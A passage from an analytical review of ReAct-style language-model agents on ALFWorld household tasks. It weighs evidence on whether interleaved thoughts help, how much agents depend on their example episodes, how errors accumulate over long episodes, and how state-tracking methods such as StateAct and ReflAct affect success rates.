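| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Mistakes | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Explained mistakes | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |

Many of these differences could be due to chance. With 60 games, a success rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and two prompts have to differ by roughly 18 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The intervals that Bhambri and colleagues published are narrower because they correspond to about 100 games for every model. The baseline for GPT-3.5 Instruct also changed between versions, from 44.7 to 50.7 percent. The placebo prompt lowers that model's success rate by four points relative to the older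 baseline and by ten relative to the newer one.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed 42 of the 60 games without thoughts and 16 with them. That gap is far too large to be chance, so with this prompt, thoughts made this model much worse at the games.

Moving the thoughts to the start raised the scores of all four OpenAI models by 11 to 20 points. This is good evidence against the claim that an agent benefits from alternating between thinking and acting. The agent still writes a plan and then follows it, so the result isn't evidence against reasoning. All five models scored 3 to 13 points lower when the plan was generic than when it named the objects and places, which suggests that the plan's content had some value.

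One episode shows how a thought in the middle of a task can hurt an agent's performance. The agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It was holding the pencil at shelf 1, so one command would have finished the task. Instead, it wrote that shelf 1 was empty and that it should therefore look for another shelf. It then rejected shelf 2 because there was a mug on it. Many thoughts later, it was considering whether to put the pencil on a desk. When all the thoughts came at the start, the agent completed the task.

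Verma and colleagues expected the placebo to ruin performance if the content of the thoughts was responsible for ReAct's success. Instead, scores rose slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo and both versions of GPT-4. But Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6 to 30 percent, or from 34 games to 18, and GPT-3.5 Instruct fell by about ten points. These were the only two models that did better with ReAct than with Act. The simplest reading is that the content of thoughts matters to the models that benefit from thoughts. For the others, neither useful thoughts nor useless ones helped much. Verma and colleagues acknowledge Claude's decline but still conclude that ReAct's performance doesn't come from the content of the thoughts, which is a stronger conclusion than Claude's results support.

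The journal version includes similar tests on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where changing the placement or content of thoughts again made little difference. No prompt scored above 9 percent, so there was little success to attribute to the thoughts.

### How much does the agent depend on its examples?

In the second set of experiments, the researchers kept helpful thoughts and changed the example tasks. They replaced the names of objects and receptacles with synonyms, changed the object's destination while adding some pointless repeated actions, or shortened each example to the fewest possible commands. In other prompts, they used examples of a different type of chore.

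| Exemplars | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50 |
| New destination, repeated actions | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One of each type (six in all) | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50 |
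| One of two from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20 | 60 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

When both exemplars came from a different type of chore, every model's success rate fell to between 0 and 6.6 percent. No other change had such a consistent effect, and chance can't explain it. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the exemplars, which they call approximate retrieval, rather than reasoning about the task. They argue that all ALFWorld chores follow the same rules and share up to 80 percent of their actions, so an agent that understood one type should be able to do another.

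A simpler explanation for much of the fall is that most of the swaps left the exemplars without a command the agent needed, and the agent has no other guide to how commands are worded. The next table lists the swaps and the missing commands, which follow from the rules of each chore.

| Chore in the game | Chore in both exemplars | Needed command that the exemplars lack |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Examine in light | put |
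| Clean and place | Cool and place | clean |
| Heat and place | Pick and place | heat |
| Cool and place | Pick two and place | cool |
| Examine in light | Clean and place | use lamp |
| Pick two and place | Heat and place | none |

An agent that has never seen "heat mug 1 with microwave 1" cannot know that the game accepts this command, and guessing from how real kitchens work would mislead it. The shared 80 percent of actions helps little when the missing one is essential, so an agent could reason well and still fail.

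GPT-3.5 Instruct also did badly when the exemplars contained every command it needed. In a further test, it had to move two objects after seeing exemplars in which someone moves one. It only had to repeat the same steps for the second object, but its success rate fell from 52 to 9 percent. When it had to move one object after seeing heating exemplars, its success rate fell from 18 percent to zero. This second result is weaker evidence, because 18 percent is only about four of the 24 pick-and-place games. Still, the two-object test supports Bhambri and colleagues' view that the model was copying the structure of the example episodes.

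GPT-3.5 Turbo also depended on its examples when all the thoughts came at the start, instead of alternating with actions as in ReAct. When Bhambri and colleagues repeated the swap with this arrangement, its success rate fell from 46.6 to 10.4 percent. Their tables have no score for an action-only prompt with swapped examples, so they don't show whether thoughts make an agent more or less dependent on its examples.

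Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well with one relevant exemplar as with two, but GPT-3.5 Instruct succeeded only a third as often with one. Of the four models that could process the six-exemplar prompt, three scored within five points of their standard ReAct results, and Claude 3 Opus scored about seven points lower. That prompt always placed the relevant exemplar last, the position that worked best for GPT-3.5 Turbo in a preliminary test. Evidently, the prompt didn't have to identify the type of chore, as long as it included an example of it.

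The synonym test is unreliable because of an error in the prompt. The researchers intended to replace words with synonyms, such as "fridge" with "refrigerator" and "pot" with "saucepan", but they also changed parts of longer words. In the printed exemplar, the command to open the fridge reads "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", and "potato" has become "saucepanato". An agent that copied this misspelling of "open" would fail to open anything. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall to 1.6 percent is therefore weak evidence of whether it understands synonyms. The small drops for GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus are more surprising.

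The exemplars with the shortest solutions roughly doubled GPT-4's score, to 50 percent for the March version and 53.3 percent for the June version. They lowered the scores of the other three models. In these exemplars, the agent goes straight to the object without searching. GPT-4 apparently didn't need a demonstration of how to search, and the shorter prompt may have made the sequence of subgoals clearer.

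### Why do ReAct scores differ so much between studies?

Yao and colleagues also ran a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, and it completed 78.4 percent of the unseen games. Using the same method, Bhambri and colleagues got scores of 23.3 and 26.7 percent from two versions of GPT-4. GPT-4 is much more capable than GPT-3 by most measures, so something other than planning ability must account for the difference.

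The results depend partly on formatting, because the game accepts only exact commands. GPT-4o, a later model, scored zero with every prompt that Bhambri and colleagues tried, including the action-only one. It explained its choices on the same line as its commands or justified earlier failures, and the researchers chose not to extract the commands with a program. The Claude models also scored zero at first. Telling the models to give one action at a time and nothing else fixed this for Claude 3 Opus but reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 1 percent.

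ReAct's prompt is a transcript for the model to continue. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Instruct were built to continue text, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were built for conversation, which may be why the older design did better. A chat model that starts writing thoughts could easily start explaining and stop producing valid commands. That would fit GPT-4's drop from 70 percent without thoughts to 26.7 percent with them, although Bhambri and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They did find that the command immediately after a thought was invalid 40 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

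Newer models still have this problem. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) has no ReAct scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1 because both kept writing commands that the game didn't recognize. With other prompting methods in the same study, Gemini completed at least 80 percent of the pick-and-place, cleaning and heating games, so it could plan these chores.

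Model size also matters. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a ReAct agent built on the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B completed 7 to 16 percent of the games, depending on the test set. A low ReAct baseline may therefore reflect a small model, a poor match between the model and the prompt format, or a real failure to plan. An improvement over such a baseline is hard to interpret unless the study rules out the first two explanations.

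### Do thoughts help newer models?

All the models in the exemplar experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so those experiments can't show how current agents behave. More recent comparisons suggest that the value of thoughts depends on the task. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) ran ReAct with and without its thoughts on several kinds of task, using both ordinary language models and reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Removing the thoughts raised both groups' scores on tasks that mainly involve carrying out structured steps, but reasoning remained important for more complex tasks. ALFWorld includes some steps that need no deliberation, such as walking to the next unopened cabinet, and others that probably do, such as deciding what to do after "Nothing happens".

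Thoughts helped an agent solve ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes an agent with a "think" tool for writing private notes. Removing the tool lowered the agent's score from 57.5 to 51.75 percent, a difference too large to put down to chance, and cut its running cost by 32 percent. Without the tool, the agent still scored more than 20 points above a simple prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, so most of its advantage came from other parts of the design, such as dividing the work into roles and running code to check answers. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of private notes from the benefit of generating more text before acting. Because these puzzles are very different from household chores, the result shows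 only that thoughts can still help a recent agent.

Training may matter as much as the age of the model. Yao and colleagues compared four prompting methods on questions that require several Wikipedia articles. ReAct was the worst of the four for versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters, which struggled to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. Once trained on 3,000 successful episodes, the models did best with ReAct, so a model that can't use thoughts shown in a prompt may still learn to use them through training.

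Newer agents can also work without solved examples. The starting prompt in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) contains none and explains the ReAct format in a few lines. The agent receives the list of available actions at every step and has at most 25 steps per episode. It doesn't have to guess the wording of a command, but with no example to copy, it has to work out the subgoals itself. This makes the setup a better test of planning than the original prompt.

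Better models haven't removed ReAct's weakness on longer chores. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* reports full ReAct results for Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model with 235 billion parameters. The model's overall success rate on the 134 unseen games works out to about 61 percent, between PaLM's average and best scores in 2022. It completed 96 percent of the pick-and-place games and 78 percent of the examine-in-light games, which are the two shortest types of chore. On the longer single-object chores, it completed 55 percent of the cleaning games, 57 percent of the heating games and 38 percent of the cooling games. It completed seven of the 17 two-object games, the same number as PaLM with its best prompt.

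## Do ReAct agents get worse as episodes grow longer?

ReAct agents often do worse on tasks that need more commands, and their failed episodes are longer than their successful ones. Both can happen even if agents do not become less reliable as an episode goes on. An agent with a steady error rate will fail more often on longer tasks, and an agent that gets stuck early will still run to the step limit. In experiments that keep the task fixed and change only the history, a history full of failed commands does some harm, at least to small models, but agents do far worse with no history at all.

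### How quickly do small errors add up?

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, that the steps don't affect one another, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

An agent that gets 98 percent of its steps right would complete 82 percent of ten-step tasks and 36 percent of fifty-step tasks. It would finish the heated-mug task 87 percent of the time if it took the shortest route of seven commands, and 45 percent of the time if it needed 39 commands.

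Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the task length $H$ at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The success rate falls to 50% at about 34 steps with $p = 0.98$, and at about 69 steps with $p = 0.99$. An improvement of one percentage point, which would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete half the time.

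The formula leaves out recovery, but an ALFWorld agent can recover from most mistakes. Suppose an agent needs 38 good commands, as in the heated-mug episode, and 10 percent of its commands are bad. If one bad command ruined the task, the agent would succeed 1.8 percent of the time. If a bad command only wastes a step, the agent can issue up to twelve of them within a 50-step budget, and it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time.

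The formula also treats errors as independent, but one mistake may make the next more likely, because the agent has misunderstood something or copies its own earlier text. Ignoring these chains of errors makes the formula's estimate of success too high, while ignoring recovery makes it too low.

Even if results matched $p^n$ exactly, they wouldn't show that agents get worse during an episode, since $p$, the chance of getting a step right, stays the same throughout. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, points out that success rates fall as episodes grow longer whether the error rate is constant or rising. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure the error rate at each step.

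### Does it help if the agent keeps restating its goal?

Nikolai Rozanov and Marek Rei developed *StateAct* because they noticed that agents drift from their goal in long interactions and make poor use of long prompts. Before each command, a StateAct agent writes down the goal, its current location and what it is holding, followed by a thought if it needs one. In one example, the agent sees a tomato on countertop 2. It writes that it must put a clean tomato in the fridge, that it is at countertop 2 and that its hands are empty, then takes the tomato.

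The model writes all of this in a single reply, and no program corrects it. The solved examples in the prompt come from ReAct, with the extra lines added. The tomato example also lists the places the agent has visited, but the full prompt for heating chores does not.

With GPT-3.5, StateAct completed 77.0 percent of the unseen games and ReAct 63.7 percent. StateAct also did better with GPT-4o-mini (71.9 against 68.2 percent) and Mixtral-8x22B (83.7 against 72.6). Across five smaller open models, the average was 58 percent with ReAct and 66 percent with StateAct, but nearly all of that gain came from Qwen2.5-7B, which completed 10 percent with ReAct and 46 percent with StateAct. It completed 31 percent with no thoughts, so ReAct's format seems to have suited it badly.

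Most of the improvement came from restating the goal. Across the five open models, adding the goal to ReAct raised the average success rate from 58 to 65 percent, while adding only the location and inventory left it at 58. Rozanov and Rei suggest that tracking the agent's state isn't the main difficulty in ALFWorld.

StateAct's success rate also depends on format. It fell from 77.0 to 58.5 percent when GPT-3.5 wrote the same information in JSON, a notation for structured data, while ReAct's barely changed. This drop was larger than the method's original gain, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to better memory of the goal.

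StateAct's episodes were also shorter, averaging 19.11 steps against ReAct's 31.49, not counting ReAct's thoughts as steps. Both agents succeeded less often in episodes that took more steps. ReAct solved none of its 24 episodes of 40 to 50 steps, while StateAct solved four of its six. Rozanov and Rei conclude that tracking the goal and state helps agents with long tasks.

### Do long episodes cause failures, or do failures make episodes long?

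Sorting episodes by the number of steps taken can't show whether agents get worse as episodes grow longer, because a game normally ends early only if the agent succeeds. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) notes that running out of time is the only way to fail in ALFWorld. An agent that never works out how to cool an object but completes every other chore within 30 steps would succeed in all the short episodes and fail all the long ones, even though length didn't cause its failures.

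The difficulty of a game adds to the problem. If the mug is in the last cabinet, the agent takes more steps to find it and has more chances to make a mistake. Hard games would therefore be common among long episodes even if agents could fail early.

The long StateAct and ReAct episodes also cover different sets of games. StateAct may have finished many of ReAct's 24 long games in far fewer steps, which would make it quicker at ordinary tasks but not necessarily better at long ones. The counts are also puzzling, because ReAct's success rate implies about 49 failures and StateAct's about 31, so 25 of ReAct's failures and nearly all of StateAct's must lie outside the 40-to-50-step group. Rozanov and Rei may have counted episodes that hit the limit separately, or some episodes may have ended early for a technical reason, such as a full prompt.

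The difference in average steps is better evidence of efficiency. If successful episodes took 15 steps with both methods and every failure took 50, StateAct's higher success rate alone would lower the average by about 4.7 steps. The actual difference was 12.4, so StateAct probably took fewer steps in its successful episodes too.

*Reason-Plan-ReAct* (2025) tested whether ReAct fails because it runs out of steps. The test used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on questions about business data that the paper's own agent had answered but on which ReAct had reached its limit of 20 steps. Rerunning ReAct with a limit of 100 steps improved its performance by only 4.8 percent on average. Most of these runs had evidently gone wrong in a way that extra steps didn't fix, much like the two-object chores that a trained ALFWorld agent failed even with 150 steps.

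### Do chores with longer solutions have lower success rates?

A task's optimal length doesn't depend on what the agent does, so it is a better basis for comparison. Wang, Yan and colleagues reported separate success rates for short tasks (up to four commands), medium tasks (five to seven) and long tasks (more than seven). They were studying milestone-guided training, which rewards an agent for reaching subgoals as well as for finishing the task.

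The table compares their results with predictions from $p^n$, shown in brackets, all as percentages. The predictions use each agent's score on short tasks and assume task lengths of four, six and eight commands, so the predicted rate for long tasks is the square of the rate for short ones.

| Agent | Short | Medium (predicted) | Long (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 71.4 | 33.7 (60) | 49.8 (51) |
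| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReAct | 84.8 | 50.7 (78) | 58.7 (72) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ReAct | 18.2 | 10.5 (8) | 2.0 (3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReAct | 45.0 | 23.4 (30) | 17.6 (20) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewarded only for success | 76.7 | 73.9 (67) | 53.5 (59) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded only for success | 84.1 | 79.7 (77) | 64.7 (71) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, milestone-guided | 96.8 | 87.0 (95) | 92.9 (94) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, milestone-guided | 95.1 | 94.9 (93) | 90.0 (90) |

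All four ReAct agents did best on short tasks, but only the two small models got steadily worse as tasks got longer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on medium tasks than on long ones. Milestone-guided training removed most of the performance difference between short and long tasks.

The prediction for long tasks is within seven points of the result for every agent except Gemini, because the long tasks are all two-object chores. An agent that delivers one object 70 percent of the time, and is just as reliable with the next, will deliver both 49 percent of the time. An agent can therefore do much worse on these chores than on one-object chores without getting worse during the episode. The match is also partly luck, since each evaluation used 128 games, of which only about 20 would have been long, and a score on 20 games has a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

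The prediction fails for GPT-4o and Gemini on medium tasks (cleaning, heating and cooling). GPT-4o completed 57 percent of the heating games but 22 percent of the cooling games, and Gemini completed 69 and 27 percent. Heating and cooling need the same number of commands, so length can't explain these gaps.

Other studies disagree about whether the longest chores are the hardest. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) tested ReAct with three models, and all of them scored lowest on two-object chores. The strongest completed 59 percent of these, compared with 92 percent of the pick-and-place games. But all six models in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) did better on two-object chores than on cleaning, heating or cooling, often by a wide margin. That study classes the last three as chores with a dependency, because the agent must treat the object before putting it away. For those models, fitting in the extra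 step at the right point was harder than repeating a simple delivery.

Task-specific training can nearly eliminate the gap. *AttnSR* (2026) reports results for three trained agents on all 274 test games, seen and unseen. Two of them solved 40 of the 41 two-object games, and the third solved 37.

### Does a longer history make mistakes more likely?

Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needs no plan, to separate execution from planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

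The error rate per turn also rose, so the failures did not come only from a constant risk adding up over more turns. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and controlled what share were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text accounts for some of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further when the history contained more errors, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a pattern of mistakes.

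They also read annotated failures from ALFWorld and judged that about 48 percent resembled self-conditioning, typically because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. Repetition can also have other causes, since an agent that never understood a command would keep misusing it whatever its history contained.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested the effect in ALFWorld. They stopped episodes played by Qwen3-8B a quarter of the way or halfway through, then resumed copies of each from the same room state with the same number of steps left. Before resuming, they added failed commands and the game's error replies to the history in some copies, and the same number of neutral turns, matched for length, in others. The table shows by how many percentage points each change lowered the success rate.

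| Turns inserted | Point in episode | Failed commands | Neutral turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a quarter | 4.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | a quarter | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | a quarter | 8.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | half | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | half | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | half | 8.8 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

This is the most direct evidence that the history can hurt a household agent, because only the history changed. With three inserted turns, about two-thirds of the harm came from the extra text and one-third from the fact that the text recorded failures. Deleting one real failure from the history raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, but on a different set of episodes. Deletion also shortens the history, so removing the errors may not account for all of the improvement.

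The experimental effects are much smaller than the differences in ordinary play. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1 percent of games where its history contained no failed commands, but only 6.7 percent of those where failed commands made up at least 40 percent of the text. Some of this gap may be the accumulated effect of many failed commands, but much of it probably reflects difficulty, since hard games produce more errors and are also lost more often, as Wang, An and colleagues point out.

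Removing failures from the history can also lower an agent's success rate. *When to Forget* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) restarted planning tasks, such as choosing courses or arranging travel, from identical points. Qwen3-8B succeeded 95.5 percent of the time with its failures left in the history, 90.1 percent with a block of them deleted, and 80.8 percent with the block replaced by a summary. In these tasks, a failed attempt rules out an option, so an agent that forgets the attempt may repeat it. The comparison somewhat favours keeping the failures, because it included only tasks that the agent had already completed with its full history.

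These results are compatible. The failed commands that Wang, An and colleagues inserted gave the agent little useful information, whereas a record that cabinet 4 is empty lets it skip that cabinet.

*Bayesian Language Decision* (2026) confirms that agents need some record of what they have done, but it found no benefit from showing them more than the last eight interactions. It varied how much history the acting model could see in 125 tasks from BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds with written instructions. The model completed 13.6 percent of the tasks with no history, 54.4 percent with the last four interactions, 60.0 percent with eight and 59.2 percent with twelve.

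Trained ALFWorld agents show a similar benefit from longer histories. In *PGPO* (2026), agents trained by either of two methods did better when the researchers lengthened the history to four interactions. In *RLiD* (2026), a two-billion-parameter model completed 77.6 percent of the unseen games when it saw only its last two steps and 93.3 percent when it saw six. However, other parts of the program also changed between those versions, and a later run with two steps reached 91.8 percent. A better-matched comparison kept the two-step history and added a list of visited and unvisited receptacles, which raised the success rate from 91.8 to 97.8 percent. Without the list, the agent looped around three or four receptacles in many of the failed episodes.

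A short, accurate summary may therefore be more useful than a long transcript. Serval tested this with an artificial record-keeping task of up to 400 steps, in which Qwen3-8B had to number each record and flag any code it had seen before. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. But when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs.

In another test, Serval made one of the model's own numbers too high by ten. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, the model recovered within two steps every time. This supports the idea behind StateAct, but Serval's program always supplied a correct count. A StateAct agent writes its own record, which matched the true state 88 percent of the time, so it could copy a wrong entry from its previous turn and carry the mistake forward.

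The model also made about six times as many errors per step in recognizing repeated codes after step 200 as before. When a code repeated after five or 40 steps, however, the model missed it no more often late in the task than early on. A 50-step ALFWorld episode ends long before errors became common, although its observations are wordier than Serval's records.

### Does the decline persist in current reasoning models?

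Reasoning models seem much less prone to self-conditioning. When Sinha and colleagues turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, its accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. They offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning trains these models to succeed, not just to continue the text, and the program removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model's reasoning on each turn starts afresh.

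Thinking also let models carry out far more steps within one reply. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. Without thinking, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six. These calculations follow a known procedure, so they show that a model can carry out many steps reliably, but they don't test whether it can search a house.

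Recent general-purpose models still fail in ALFWorld, though not always after a string of errors. Wang, An and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 completed 80.5 percent of the episodes in which it entered no invalid command and 33.3 percent of those in which it entered at least one. But only 9.4 percent of its episodes contained an invalid command, so about three-quarters of its failures happened without any. More than 90 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's failures also happened without any. A history full of failed commands can't be the main reason these two models fail. By contrast, 77.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's episodes contained an invalid command, as did more than 90 percent of its failures.

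The best result for a general-purpose model that could see the whole episode leaves little room for a decline with length. In *Organize then Retrieve* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, completed all but four of the 134 unseen games (97.0 percent). Even if all four failures had been two-object chores, it would have completed 13 of the 17 chores of that type, compared with seven for PaLM with its best ReAct prompt.

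## How do agents lose track of the room and the goal?

Even with its whole history in the prompt, an agent can misjudge where it is, what it is holding or where it has already looked. The standard game never lists these facts together, so the agent must infer them from earlier commands and replies. If it gets one wrong, its next command may fail, and the game's reply to a failed command rarely reveals the mistake.

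### What does the agent have to infer?

A belief state is an estimate of the complete state of the room, based on everything the agent has seen and done. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, write it as

$$b_t = P(s_t \mid h_t),$$

the probability of each possible state $s_t$ given the history $h_t$.

In ALFWorld, an agent that reads its history correctly knows where it is standing, what it is holding, which doors it has opened and whether it has heated the mug. It is mainly uncertain about where the unseen objects are.

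Kumar and colleagues wrote a program that tracks both parts. For each object, it starts with equal probabilities for all the receptacles where ALFWorld might have placed it. If the agent searches receptacle $c$ and doesn't find the object, the probability for $c$ drops to zero and the probability for every other receptacle $r$ rises:

$$b_{t+1}(r) = \frac{b_t(r)}{1 - b_t(c)}.$$

Suppose the mug is equally likely to be in any of the 29 receptacles in the heated-mug kitchen, so each starts with a probability of 1/29. If the agent finds cabinet 1 empty, the probability for each of the other 28 rises to 1/28. After the agent finds twenty receptacles empty, the probability for each of the remaining nine is 1/9. If the agent sees the mug, the probability for that location becomes 1.

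Most language-model agents have no such program. They have to reconstruct the same information from the text each time they choose a command.

### How does one mistake become a loop?

In Yao and colleagues' knife-cleaning game, the Act agent tried to wash knife 1 while holding it at a countertop. It then repeated a cycle of six commands. Three moved it between countertops, and the other three failed for different reasons but got the same reply.

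| Location | Command | Reply | Reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countertop 1 | clean knife 1 | Nothing happens | the agent is not at the sink |
| Countertop 3 | take knife 2 | Nothing happens | its hands are full |
| Countertop 2 | take knife 1 | Nothing happens | it is already holding knife 1 |

The transcript ends after three full cycles. The description at countertop 2 no longer listed knife 1, but the agent kept trying to take the knife.

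This agent wrote no thoughts. In the same game, the ReAct-IM agent wrote a false thought about finding "a clean knife", which omitted the step of washing it. After putting the dirty knife on the countertop, the agent kept writing that it needed to put the knife there and got "Nothing happens" five times because its hands were already empty.

Jeonghye Kim and colleagues describe a similar failure in *ReflAct*. A ReAct agent had to put a clean soap bar on a countertop. It took a soap bottle from cabinet 1, put it back, and then decided to go to cabinet 1 to look for the soap bar, though it had already seen what was inside. Because it was already there, the command failed and the agent got stuck in a loop. When the researchers returned to the point of that decision and replaced the agent's thought with a statement of its situation in relation to its goal, the agent searched elsewhere and completed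 the task.

The reply "Nothing happens" can mislead an agent even when the object it needs is in front of it. In an episode from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it picked up a hand towel and couldn't wash it. It later found a cloth but couldn't take it because it was still holding the towel. The agent couldn't tell from the reply whether its hands were full or the cloth was impossible to pick up.

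Loops also account for many failures of a recent model. *SkillDAG* (2026) classified the 46 failures of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.7 in 140 ALFWorld games. In 32 of them, the agent kept repeating commands that did nothing, most often because the object it wanted was somewhere else. The agent explored correctly but ran out of steps in only eight.

One reason agents repeat a failed command is that it stays in the prompt, where the model can copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied this in small models that call software tools. Telling a model not to repeat a failed call didn't reduce repetition. Deleting the failed call didn't solve the problem either, because it restored the exact prompt that had produced the mistake. Blocking exact repeats did lead the models to write different calls. This suggests that an agent needs new information after a failure, such as "you are not at the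 sink", not just a warning.

Some agents get stuck repeating an action in the wrong place. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), an agent trained to imitate demonstrations washed a cloth and then tried to put it in a cabinet without leaving the sink. It repeated that command for more than 30 steps, until the episode ended.

### Why can a thought make things worse?

A thought makes the model more certain of its next command, whether or not the thought is correct. Kim and colleagues measured this certainty using entropy. If the model gives action $a$ the probability $\pi(a \mid c)$ in context $c$, the entropy is

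$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c).$$

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability, and highest when every action is equally likely. With natural logarithms, two equally likely actions give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 95 and 5 percent gives about 0.20.

Llama-3.1-8B's averages were 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If these use natural logarithms, the model's uncertainty was about equal to an even choice among 3.4 commands without thoughts and 1.35 with them. Some of the difference may be because the two agents took different actions and ended up in different situations.

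A second test avoids that problem by changing only the thought. The agent had to heat an apple and had just opened the microwave. Without a thought, the model gave the heating command the highest probability, but gave some to putting the apple down or going elsewhere. A relevant thought made suitable commands more likely, while thoughts with false or conflicting information made unsuitable ones more likely. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the thought and less on the rest of the history.

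The accuracy of the thoughts therefore matters. Suppose a model chooses the right command 60 percent of the time without thoughts, 95 percent of the time with a correct thought, and 5 percent of the time with a false one. Thinking then improves its choices only if more than about 61 percent of its thoughts are correct.

Certainty also makes loops more likely. For illustration, if a model gives a wrong command a probability of 40 percent at every step, it has about a 1 percent chance of choosing it five times in a row. At 95 percent, the chance is 77 percent. A thought that would save time if correct can therefore keep an agent repeating the same wrong command if it is false.

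In tests with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, the ReAct agent failed some games that the agent without thoughts completed. The opposite also happened, and thoughts helped overall. GPT-4o failed 20 of the 134 games with thoughts and 32 without them. False thoughts may not explain every game that only ReAct failed, because even a harmless change to a prompt can alter the outcome of some games.

### Does it help to compare the current state with the goal?

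A ReAct prompt asks the agent to consider its current condition and plan its future actions, while ReflAct, the method Kim and colleagues propose, asks it to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before choosing a command. For example, after finding a spray bottle, a ReAct agent might write that it now needs to take it, while a ReflAct agent would write that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the spray bottle it must put on the toilet.

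Such a reflection can help the agent diagnose a failed command. In one episode, the agent picked up a lettuce at a countertop and tried to cool it with the fridge, but the game printed "Nothing happens". The agent wrote that it was still at the countertop and needed to be at the fridge, then went there and cooled the lettuce.

The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld games that each agent completed in the original study.

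| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

ReflAct did best with all four models, but its gain over ReAct ranged from two points, or three games, with the larger Llama model to 31 points with the smaller one. Kim and colleagues also report that the ReflAct agent completed every game that both of the other agents completed. With Llama-3.1-8B, this standard is fairly easy to meet because the agent without thoughts completed only 29 games.

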